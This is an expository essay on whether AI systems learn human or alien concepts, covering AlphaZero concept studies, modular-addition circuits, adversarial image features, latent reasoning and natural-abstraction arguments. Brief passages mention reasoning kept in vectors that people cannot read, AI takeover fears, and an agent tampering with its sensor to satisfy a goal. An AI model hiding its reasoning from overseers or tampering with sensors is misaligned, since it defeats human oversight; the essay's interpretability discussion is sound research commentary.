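McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, most of which appeared after about 32,000 of the million training steps. They also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position using only the difference in pieces between the two sides. The weights that worked best were close to the values in beginners' books, where a queen is worth about nine pawns, although these values were not supplied to AlphaZero. A queen's value follows from the rules and from what wins games, so this is a small but clear example of an environment leading a very different learner to a human concept.

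The match between AlphaZero's internal states and human concepts got worse in some places as AlphaZero improved. Stockfish, a chess program with a human-written formula for judging positions, calculates a score for threats. AlphaZero's internal states at first predicted this score increasingly well, and later less well. AlphaZero may have developed its own notion of a threat, or it may have stored the same notion in a form that a simple weighted sum can't recover. McGrath and colleagues also broke down the network's activity into recurring patterns without using human labels, and could not explain most of the patterns in its later layers.

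Separate training runs also led to different choices. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the second reply between 85% and 90%. These are preferences rather than concepts, but they show that identical learners in the same environment can settle on different answers when neither is better.

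### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps with some task and contains nothing superfluous. They represent each concept as a list of weights on the internal numbers of one layer of the network.

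Schut and colleagues started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, chose different moves. For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it rates highest and several worse ones. The researchers looked for the simplest weighted sum that was higher at each step of the best line than at the matching step of the worse lines. For good plans that work by preventing something, they looked for a sum that was lower instead. The weights then represent something that the good plan has and the bad plans lack, or the reverse.

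This gave them far more candidates than anyone could study, and many were either already familiar or useful in only one position, so they applied two filters.

The first filter was teachability. For each candidate, they collected other positions in which the same weights separated the best line from a worse one. As a student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of such positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. In the examples they report, students taught this way improved much more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and after brief training reached a level that would otherwise have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

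The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activity that each produced. They tried to rebuild each candidate's weights from each set of patterns, and kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

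Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles, usually four per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero would play, but with no names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
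| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where it attacked a knight, and when Black pushed a pawn to chase it away, it retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour, which looks like a waste of time, weakened the shelter around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. This is normally a bad trade, and it would lose here if Black had not moved the pawn.

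Chess books have names for every idea in this plan, but AlphaZero combines them in an unusual way and uses them in unusual situations. A grandmaster called one of its moves useful but "not natural". Another puzzle for the same concept involves pushing a pawn in front of White's own king, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common. The concept seems reusable, since it helped both a student network and, to some extent, a grandmaster with new positions, but nobody can yet state what it is.

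The human results are only a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. Four players is a tiny sample, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The lessons may also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. The study used random positions as a comparison for the students but not for the grandmasters.

The novelty filter also tests only whether a concept is easier to build from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, and grandmasters may well understand ideas that seldom come up in their play. The teachability filter is a bigger problem for finding alien concepts, because it keeps only what another agent can learn quickly from examples. Any concept that people could not learn would probably have been removed before a grandmaster saw it. The study is good evidence that AlphaZero has some unfamiliar concepts that people can partly learn, but it provides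 almost no evidence of how many it has that they can't.

### Adding on a clock face

Nobody can yet follow AlphaZero's calculations from start to finish. Researchers have come much closer with small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. For example, a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. A person adds 10 and 3 to get 13, then subtracts 12 because 13 is more than 12.

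In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on sums that wrap around at 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing indicated that 5 comes after 4, and it was given the answers to only 30% of the possible sums. It memorised those first, and much later began to get nearly all the others right. Nanda and colleagues concluded that it had learned to treat numbers as angles.

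The same method works on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. Ten o'clock is at 300°, so its cosine is 0.5 and its sine is −0.87. Three o'clock is at 90°, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. Two school identities give the cosine and sine of the combined angle without anyone having to add 10 and 3:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

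These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is one o'clock. The network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the combined angle, rather than looking up the angle. One o'clock scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score less than 0.002 higher than its neighbours. The network gets a larger margin by using five circles. On the first, each number is 14/113 of a turn past the previous one, and on the others the step is 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, while an answer that is too high by one scores about −2.

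There is unusually strong evidence that the network depends on these circles. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from its calculations, its accuracy fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, it did slightly better. A probe would be weaker evidence, because it can detect information that the network doesn't use.

Later researchers agree about the circles but not about what the network does with them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small changes in a network's design could produce a different method, which they named after a pizza. The network finds the point halfway along the straight line between the two numbers on the circle, instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 and 11 + 2 both make 1, and both halfway points lie in the direction of 15°. All pairs with the same answer have their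 halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the point is on, or which pair of thin pizza slices it falls in.

This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint does not distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Networks make up for this by using several circles, since numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer 32.8% of the time, while three circles together gave it 91.4% of the time. Some networks seemed to run several versions of a method in parallel.

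McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two networks' methods are versions of one. If they were not, it would be a serious difficulty for convergence, because two nearly identical networks would have learned different ways to do the same simple task from the same data. The researchers compare the shared method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders. A number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it leaves 10 when divided by 13, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a rough set of candidates, and the right answer is the one on which the groups agree.

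Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that networks don't naturally learn the clock method, although it is possible in theory. They downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the two methods and found almost the same disc-shaped arrangement in both kinds. Much the same group wrote both of these papers, so it would be good for others to confirm the results. If the conclusion is right, Nanda and colleagues identified the circles correctly but misdescribed one step of the calculation.

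The circular arrangement of numbers is a concept only in a modest sense, because the network uses it for every sum but has no other task to use it for. Mathematicians have known the identities for centuries, and anyone with school trigonometry can learn it. But it is a clear example of how two minds can reach the same answers by different methods. A person and the network agree on all 12,769 sums, so they would share a concept if sorting cases the same way were enough. The person adds by counting on from one of the numbers. The network does not need the idea that one number follows another, and on most of its circles consecutive numbers are far apart. Minsky thought that any mind would find counting long before an alternative. This network found an alternative, though it only had to handle 113 numbers, with no largest one.

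Specialists also needed more than two years of argument to get this far with one of the simplest networks anyone studies, so even a concept people can learn may be hard to find when nobody knows what to look for.

### Image features that people overlook

Researchers can change a photograph of a dog so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier labels it a frog with high confidence. They call such pictures adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the changes contain real information about frogs that people do not notice. For years, many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as simple malfunctions.

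In a well-known experiment, researchers altered small pictures from ten classes so that a classifier would take each one for the next class on the list, then changed its label to match. A picture that any person would call a dog was now labelled "frog". They trained a new network on these apparently wrong labels and tested it on ordinary pictures with ordinary labels. If the network had learned from what people see, it would have called dogs frogs and scored close to zero. It was right about 44% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

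Faint patterns in real photographs predict what the photographs show, and a network can learn to recognise dogs and frogs from these patterns alone. If these patterns are concepts, they are new ones, because nobody had a word for them or knew they were there.

People are slightly sensitive to the subtle image patterns that affect classifiers. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two copies of the same photograph, one altered so that classifiers would label it a cat, for example, and the other altered so that they would label it something else. Neither looked anything like a cat, but when asked which was more cat-like, people chose the first more often than chance would predict. The effect was small, but it appeared even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a brightness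 scale of 0 to 255. This suggests that people and networks differ partly in how much weight they give these patterns. Such slight sensitivity is still a long way from learning to use the patterns, and nobody has taught people to tell dogs from frogs with them, as Schut and colleagues taught chess players to use a machine's concepts.

It is more doubtful that the patterns are concepts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues tested whether the patterns were useful for anything besides predicting labels. In several other kinds of training, such as having a network fill in missing parts of a picture, the patterns were of little use, while the features that people notice worked well in all of them. If a concept has to be reusable, these patterns are closer to the texture cue that fails on a shaved poodle than to the concept of a dog, even though they are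 real regularities in the pictures.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force that depends on mass and distance. Kepler's ellipses did not help explain how an apple falls, but Newton's force accounted for falling apples as well as tides and comets.

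Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned something like Newton's mechanics. They trained a network on the paths of planets around simulated suns until its predictions were very accurate. They then gave it a few examples of a related task, predicting the force on a planet, and examined its predictions for new cases. If the network had learned something like Newton's mechanics, those examples should have been enough for it to pick up the right law. But when Vafa and colleagues fitted a formula to its force predictions, they got what they call a nonsensical law.

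The network therefore had no usable notion of gravitational force. It is more likely to have learned a patchwork of rules, good for predicting paths and not much else, than a good theory that doesn't involve forces. Such theories are possible. Physicists can describe orbits in terms of energy instead, and a superintelligence might use some third way. But someone who knows how the energy depends on position can easily calculate the force, so a network with a theory like that should have done well on the new task. The network solved its original problem without the human concept, but there is no sign that it used an alien concept instead.

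Later work suggests that the network failed partly because it was free to use a long memory. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted even with 20 billion tokens of training data (a token is the unit in which such a network reads its input). It also reports that a similar network developed a representation of force when it could see only a planet's most recent positions. A network with a longer history can fit a curve through the past positions and extend it, much as Kepler did. If it sees only the last few positions, it has to work out how the planet's present state changes from one moment to the next, which requires something like a force. This gives some support to Minsky's argument that limited resources push minds towards similar concepts. However, the support depends on the limits being the right ones, and a superintelligence might have far more memory than the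 physicists who invented the concept of force.

In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) used networks that learned from videos to estimate how many numbers it takes to describe the state of a moving object. One example was a double pendulum, in which a second arm swings from the end of the first. A physicist needs four numbers: the angle of each arm and how fast each angle is changing. Their method estimated about 4.7. They then trained a network to predict the motion using only four numbers, without specifying what those numbers should represent, and it predicted well.

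Two of the four numbers loosely matched the angles of the arms. The team tried matching the other two to speeds, energies and various combinations, but none fitted well. When they restarted the training, the network produced the same number of variables, but the variables were different.

These variables are unfamiliar, but probably less alien than they look. They may be mixtures of the usual four quantities, much as another mind might track combinations of a gear's speed and temperature. If so, a physicist could work out the angles and speeds from the network's four numbers together, even if none of them means anything separately. The network's variables would then be translatable as a set, but they would still be different concepts from the physicist's.

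Vafa and colleagues' network lacked a human concept and seemed to have no general substitute for it, while Chen and colleagues' network had a workable substitute that people found hard to name. However, Chen and colleagues trained a separate network for each object, so they don't show that the unfamiliar variables could apply to different kinds of objects, as Newton's concept of force does.

### Reasoning without words

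A system can use familiar concepts without language, so the fact that none of these systems uses language does not by itself explain why their concepts are unfamiliar. A person who pictures how to get a sofa through a doorway is thinking about familiar things without words. AlphaZero has no words either, yet it has a human concept of what a queen is worth. A system that does use language can also have unfamiliar concepts. For example, a trading system could write in plain English that the market is "tired" and use the word for a pattern of orders that no trader has ever noticed.

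The distinction matters more now that language models can do some of their reasoning without writing it down. Models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, which people can read. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys a growing number of methods that instead keep these steps as vectors, the model's internal lists of numbers. Written steps can run to thousands of tokens, most of which only make the text flow, and having to choose one word at a time loses information. Vectors avoid both problems, but people cannot read them directly, because a single number in the list seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

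*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method in which the model feeds its last internal vector back in as its next input instead of choosing a word. In one test problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly distance, which is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres. When the researchers converted the model's first vector into the tokens it most resembled, they got 180 and 9. These are the results of the two natural first steps, 3 × 60 and 3 × 3, and the model seemed to be keeping both options open. Although it was reasoning without words, it was using the same quantities a child would use.

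That example is reassuring, but the method of reading the vector favours familiar results. It looks for the words the vector most resembles, so it always returns words, whatever the vector stands for. Quine raised the same worry about translation, that we fit what we find to the patterns we already have.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, study the part of a model's activity that it could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates each internal state's average effect, over many contexts, on what the model eventually writes. This picks out the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it mentions them (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). The model can report the states the lens picks out and reason with them flexibly, but most of its processing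 happens outside them. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place these states in a band of the model's middle layers. The idea of a global workspace comes from theories of human consciousness, and *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) compares these states to the small part of our own brain activity that we can describe and control, such as a plan to go shopping.

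If this is right, then much of what a language model deliberately works with may be in terms it could express to us, even when it writes nothing down. That would help anyone who wants to check a model's reasoning. But we would expect this from a system that learned to think by predicting human text, and we can't infer from it whether a system trained differently would have such a workspace. The lens is also poorly suited to finding alien concepts, because it identifies states by their effect on words. A concept that has no word might show up as an odd mixture of several words, or not at all.

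Processing outside the workspace does not all have to be alien, either. The brain activity that keeps people upright is just as hard to put into words, yet engineers can describe balance well. Researchers have to use other methods to find out what the rest of a model's processing contains, as Nanda and colleagues did with the circles.

### Mathematics in human notation

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts use ordinary mathematical notation, and many include proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians can therefore read the results, which may make it seem that the model thought of them in human terms.

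A proof in Lean guarantees that the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms, but it doesn't record how anybody found the proof. The addition network also gives its answers as ordinary numbers, and nobody could tell from a correct answer of 37 whether the network had counted or combined five circles. Human mathematicians also leave out most of how they reached a result, and a published proof often begins with a construction that its author found last.

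*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten earlier results from OpenAI that solve long-standing problems or make substantial progress on them. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and afterwards the model wrote the Lean proofs. The mathematics had therefore been rewritten for human readers at least once before anyone outside the company saw it. OpenAI also released the model's narration of its thinking for each result, which is better evidence of how the model reached the result than the proof is. But the narration is also written in words, and it may leave out whatever made one approach look more promising than another.

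A Lean proof can introduce new definitions, but it has to build each one from existing definitions. If the model's main idea appears as a definition in one of the manuscripts' proofs, people can translate it into human mathematics, however strange it looks and however long it takes to get used to. Such a definition is stronger evidence that the idea is translatable than any similarity score.

Even when a model's solutions are written in familiar terms, the way it searches for them may be unfamiliar to people. AlphaZero's chess moves are always legal and anyone can write them down, but Schut and colleagues had to extract from the network what led it to consider those moves. A model that does mathematics might likewise write every line of a proof in familiar terms but choose the lines using a sense of what is promising that no mathematician shares. Researchers could test this much as Schut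 and colleagues did, by finding the internal states that distinguish the approaches the model pursued from those it dropped, then checking whether mathematicians who study examples get better at choosing approaches to new problems.

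## How greater intelligence could change the concepts a mind uses

AlphaZero is far better than people at chess but can't do much else, and nobody has built a system that far exceeds people in practically every field. Predictions about how such a system would think therefore have to rest on arguments. One side expects minds to leave human concepts behind as they become more capable, while the other expects the limits every physical mind faces to keep a superintelligence's concepts fairly close to ours.

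### Pressures away from human concepts

In item 33 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky claims that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Later evidence partly contradicts him, since language models sort everyday things into much the same broad categories as people do. But those models learned from human text, and he meant his claim to cover much more powerful systems too.

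Another item on his list supports convergence on beliefs, but not necessarily on concepts. Yudkowsky thinks there is something like a single answer to what the environment is really like, because a mind with false beliefs makes wrong predictions and has to correct them. Two minds can still reach the same answers with different concepts, as a person and the clock-face network do on every sum. Wentworth also accepts that good performance alone doesn't guarantee familiar concepts. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he points out that a system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs and still behave perfectly, though everything in between would look like noise. He expects familiar concepts because training favours solutions that keep working when the data or the system's internal settings change slightly.

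*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes three pressures towards alien concepts. One is that the world can be divided into concepts in many ways, and which ones a mind uses depends on its needs and design. This applies to simple minds as much as to highly intelligent ones, so it gives no reason to expect concepts to become stranger as intelligence grows.

Greater intelligence could lead a system away from human concepts, because better concepts than ours may be alien. A system working on hard scientific questions might invent mathematical structures that no human has thought of. Developing new concepts takes computing power, and using them can too. Calculating a cannonball's path with quantum mechanics, for example, would take vastly more computation than using Newton's laws and give the same answer. Other new concepts save work, as when a mathematician recognises an unfamiliar problem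 as a case of something already solved. The more computing power a system has, the less the extra computation matters.

A third possibility is that the world is very unlike our picture of it, in which case a mind that models it more accurately will have concepts less like ours. This seems likely for fundamental physics, but it doesn't follow for the rest of a mind's concepts. Physicists, for example, use quantum mechanics every day without changing how they think about chairs.

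### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, conjectures that once models pass roughly human level, their concepts will still be crisp but increasingly alien. Evan Hubinger describes this view in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), warning that the account is his own interpretation. The simplest models are easy to understand because one can read off how much weight they give each input. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because, Olah thinks, they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused ones instead. With more capacity, the concepts become clearer. Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to understand than the older and weaker AlexNet, and he expects this improvement to continue until models reach roughly human level.

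The comparison of two image classifiers supports the rise, but the later fall is a guess. AlphaZero's drift away from the human-written score for threats resembles the fall a little, but could have other explanations. Hubinger suspects that the fall depends on who is studying the model, and that a person with AI assistance might find models easier and easier to understand, or at least no harder. But that person would have to trust the assistant's translation, which is different from understanding the concepts.

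A more basic objection is that concepts don't vary along a single dimension. The curve assumes that every improving system passes through a stage of human-like concepts, but a system could go from worse than human to better than human through concepts that are about as useful as ours and quite different. It could also have some concepts cruder than ours, some similar and some more advanced, and be hard to understand even if it performed at human level overall.

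Defenders of the curve reply that some patterns, such as trees, are so prominent that any mind living among them would notice them. That is plausible for trees, but we wouldn't know about equally useful patterns that people can't notice. The mistakes of weaker systems are more informative. If their concepts were just worse versions of ours, they should make roughly the mistakes that small children make. But some image classifiers mistake a dog for a frog because of changes to a photograph that adults can't see, and no child does that, so at least some classifiers seem to have been developing different concepts from ours.

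### A litre of air

The case for continuity starts from how much a mind would have to track if it used no summaries at all. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> molecules. It takes three numbers to record where a molecule is and three more to record its velocity. With 64 bits for each number, a common level of precision in computing, that comes to 384 bits per molecule:

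2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> × 384 ≈ 10<sup>25</sup> bits

Storing the position and velocity of every molecule in a liter of air would take more than a trillion one-terabyte drives. For many purposes, three numbers are enough: the air's pressure, volume and temperature. Suppose someone seals the air in a rigid bottle and heats it from 20°C to 80°C. Its temperature above absolute zero rises from 293 to 353 kelvins, so its pressure rises in the same proportion, by about 20%. Knowing where every molecule was would hardly improve that prediction.

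The full record would also go out of date almost at once. Wentworth explains in AXRP that in his example of bouncing balls, each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's direction. In a simple chaotic system, the first 10 binary digits of the state after one step might depend on the first 11 digits of the starting state, and after two steps on the first 12. Eventually they depend on digits that the original measurement didn't include, however precise it was.

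In a bottle of air, each molecule collides about seven billion times a second. Even if errors only doubled with each collision, and for molecules they grow faster, a forecast that stored each number in 64 bits would last for 64 collisions, or about a hundred-millionth of a second. To forecast the molecules' positions one second ahead, a mind would need around seven billion bits for each number. But the pressure and temperature stay predictable for as long as the bottle stays sealed and its surroundings stay the same.

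In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth argues that limits on how much information a system can process lead it to use natural abstractions. A complete physical simulation doesn't need them because it passes enormous amounts of information from every place to every other, but no real system will be able to do that any time soon. A system that keeps only the information that matters at a distance can make predictions with far less computation. For example, an observer across a field can't detect the effect of a molecule's exact position in a tree, because the random movement of the air in between swamps it.

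### Summaries too large for a human mind

This is a convincing argument that a superintelligence would need summaries, but not that it would need ours. The right summary depends on the question. Pressure, volume and temperature are enough to work out whether a bottle will burst, but not whether the air in it contains enough carbon monoxide to kill someone.

A summary of a million 64-bit numbers would be more than 10<sup>17</sup> times smaller than the complete record of the litre of air, but still far too large for a person to keep in mind. Most of those numbers would be wasted on still air in a bottle, but they could be very useful for describing the wind over a city or the chemistry of a living cell. Weather centres already make forecasts from many millions of numbers, which meteorologists then describe with a much smaller set of ideas, such as fronts and storms. A superintelligence might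 be able to reason from the numbers directly, without reducing them to such ideas.

Wentworth concedes that an AI with huge hardware could handle abstractions that can't fit in a human brain. So his argument for shared concepts gets weaker as a system's capacity grows.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram wonders whether bigger brains could handle millions of common words, where human languages tend to have about 30,000. He notes that our vocabulary may seem sufficient to describe the world partly because people invented words for the things they already cared about.

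*Why do people think humans are stupid* argues that the only concepts nobody can fully grasp seem to be those too large for working memory, and that people can overcome this limit. Writing things down does let them follow calculations much too long to do in their heads, but checking each step is different from thinking with the result. For example, a forecaster can run a program that uses a million numbers without having a concept that covers them all.

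### People as quantum fields

Wentworth has also described an extreme failure of his hypothesis, in which an AI models the whole world directly in terms of quantum fields. Its model contains people, because it contains everything they consist of, and it correctly predicts what they will do and say. But its calculations never use the concept of a person. Anyone who wanted to give it an instruction about people would have to define a person in terms of quantum fields.

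The AI can predict how people would answer any question, including whether something is a person, so it could use the predicted answers as its definition. This would work as long as there were real people whose answers it could predict. Where nobody was present, the AI would need an internal stand-in for what people would have said. A stand-in can match people's answers in every training case and still go wrong elsewhere, like the network that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

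This AI resembles the Martian super-physicists, and both are unrealistic. Tracking even one litre of air in full is impractical, so no physical system could do it for a city. Wentworth doesn't expect such an AI either. The example shows that one can describe a very capable mind that doesn't think in human concepts, which is a problem for the claim that every mind must have them, but it is very weak evidence about what capable minds are usually like.

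*Some thoughts on human abstractions* describes a more realistic scenario in which most of a superhuman AI predicts the world in its own terms, while a separate part uses more human-like concepts to predict people. If the main part were good enough, the separate one might not be needed. According to the essay, the main part would probably diverge further from human concepts as the system became more capable.

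### Old concepts in new theories

People have also changed their concepts as they learned more, which is some of the best evidence of how greater understanding affects older ideas. Broadly, scientists have kept some concepts as approximations, divided others and dropped the rest.

Newtonian gravity is the usual example of a concept that scientists kept. Einstein's general theory of relativity (1915) explains falling and orbiting by the curvature of space and time rather than by Newton's force of gravity. Yet in weak gravity and at low speeds, the two theories give almost identical answers. The best-known difference in the solar system is in Mercury's orbit, which rotates 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts. Engineers therefore still use Newton's law for bridges and, with small corrections, for spacecraft.

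Scientists split the concept of weight in two. In everyday life, a heavier object both presses down harder and is harder to get moving, so one concept covers both. In 1672, the astronomer Jean Richer found that a pendulum clock set to keep time in Paris lost about two and a half minutes a day in Cayenne, near the equator. Gravity is slightly weaker there, so the pendulum weighed less even though it contained just as much matter. Newton later separated mass, which stays the same wherever an object is, from weight, which varies with gravity. The older concept still works at a market stall, but nobody could use it to plan a trip to the Moon, where a person weighs a sixth of what they do on Earth.

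Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that things released a substance called phlogiston when they burned. Chemists dropped the concept after Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning instead takes something from the air, which he called oxygen. But much of what the earlier chemists wrote can still be translated into modern terms. For example, a chemist today can tell that the gas Joseph Priestley made and called "dephlogisticated air" was oxygen.

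A superintelligence's theories would have to agree with ours wherever ours already make accurate predictions, so it could probably derive Newtonian gravity from its own physics. But it might have no reason to use it. Engineers use Newton's law because it takes less work than general relativity, and a system with far more computing power might not need to save that work. The history of science is also a biased sample, because humans invented every new scientific concept that replaced an old one, so at least some people could learn each of them.

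### Goals that depend on a discarded concept

When a mind with goals changes its concepts, the change can affect what it tries to do as well as what it believes. De Blanc uses the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent adopts a new model of the world in which its old goal may no longer be well defined. The agent then has to decide what the goal means in the new model before it can plan. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes this kind of change from learning that a particular thing exists. Discovering a new dog is a small change, but a system that stopped believing in dogs, or in human beings, could behave very differently.

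The seriousness of a crisis depends on how the concept has changed. The agent that aims to keep a region at a fixed temperature has a fairly easy problem, because quantum physics has its own account of temperature, which agrees with the old one in ordinary conditions. An agent told to make some cargo lighter has a harder problem once it distinguishes mass from weight, because "lighter" could refer to either, and taking the cargo to the Moon would reduce only its weight.

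An agent can sometimes still pursue a goal about something that doesn't exist. For example, if its goal was to keep the air in a mine free of phlogiston, it could aim for plenty of oxygen. But it couldn't pursue a goal of filling a jar with pure phlogiston, because nothing it put in the jar would count.

De Blanc rejects defining goals entirely in terms of what the agent's sensors report, which would avoid the problem because these inputs stay the same when the agent's model of the world changes. He argues that people usually want an AI to change something in the world, and a sensor reading is only a sign that it has done so. An agent that cared only about the reading might tamper with the sensor. His own method of mapping one model onto the other preserved the goal in his corridor example, but he calls it ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same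 sensors and ways of acting, while a system becoming much more intelligent might well gain new ones.

### What Wentworth and Yudkowsky predict

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth tries to trace most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to one difference, that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. If Yudkowsky is right, a faithful translation of a human concept into a strong AI's terms would be very long, in the worst case too long to fit in the system, and the problem would get worse as systems improved. Wentworth expects most human concepts to have reasonably short translations even in a very capable system, and he gives Yudkowsky's view a 10–20% chance of being basically correct.

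Yudkowsky's reply to the post is more moderate than item 33. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts related to action, and the largest in those he calls reflective, whose boundaries depend on the mind's own workings. One example is "easy to understand". An AI might have no general notion of effort and instead classify problems by how well each of seven methods works on them. He considers human values heavily reflective too, so he expects the concepts that matter most to people to be among the least likely to carry over.

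Both of these examples have good replies. Any system with limited computing power has a use for some notion of the resources a task takes, as Minsky's argument from limited resources would suggest, and that is already close to a notion of effort. On values, someone else in the same discussion argued that, from an AI's point of view, what people want is a fact about the outside world, and a very useful one for predicting what they will do. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth estimated a roughly 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. Having that representation wouldn't make a system care about those values.

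Researchers could test Yudkowsky's view against Wentworth's by taking the same few dozen human concepts, including some reflective ones, and measuring how long a description each needs in terms of the internal states of successively more capable systems. Yudkowsky's view implies that the descriptions should get longer, especially for the reflective concepts, while Wentworth's implies that most should stay short. Just finding a familiar concept in a superhuman system wouldn't settle much between them, because both men expect some overlap.

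#### Perceptual concepts

Both views are compatible with a superintelligence recognising dogs much as we do. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that once a system can reliably pick out dogs, there may be no better way to do so than by the features people use, so further improvement shouldn't make its concept stranger. It would still know far more about dogs than we do, but knowing more about something doesn't require a new concept of it.

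More knowledge can change what belongs in a category. Some biblical texts seem to count whales as fish, and biologists now classify them as mammals. Wentworth says in AXRP that whales have a lot in common with both groups, and that thinking of them as fish is still more useful for somebody studying their body shape, so he doesn't think the earlier writers had missed a natural abstraction. Biologists mostly care about genes and metabolism, for which ancestry is a much better guide. A superintelligence would probably reclassify many such borderline cases but keep the categories.

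A system that learns from people may also learn the wrong one of two very similar concepts. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* points out that to predict what people say about trees, a system needs a concept of what looks like a tree to them, which may include a good papier-mâché copy. The concept of an actual tree is less useful for this. Both concepts fit nearly every tree anyone has seen, so researchers might not notice which one a system had learned.

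#### Theoretical concepts

Alien concepts are most likely in fundamental physics. People have replaced their theories there several times, and a system that understood the world better would have reason to do so again. Wentworth's theory also gives less reason to expect human-like concepts in mathematics. He considers concepts such as the group (a set with a rule for combining its members) very natural, but acknowledges that his framework can't yet handle them because it explains concepts by how information spreads through the physical world.

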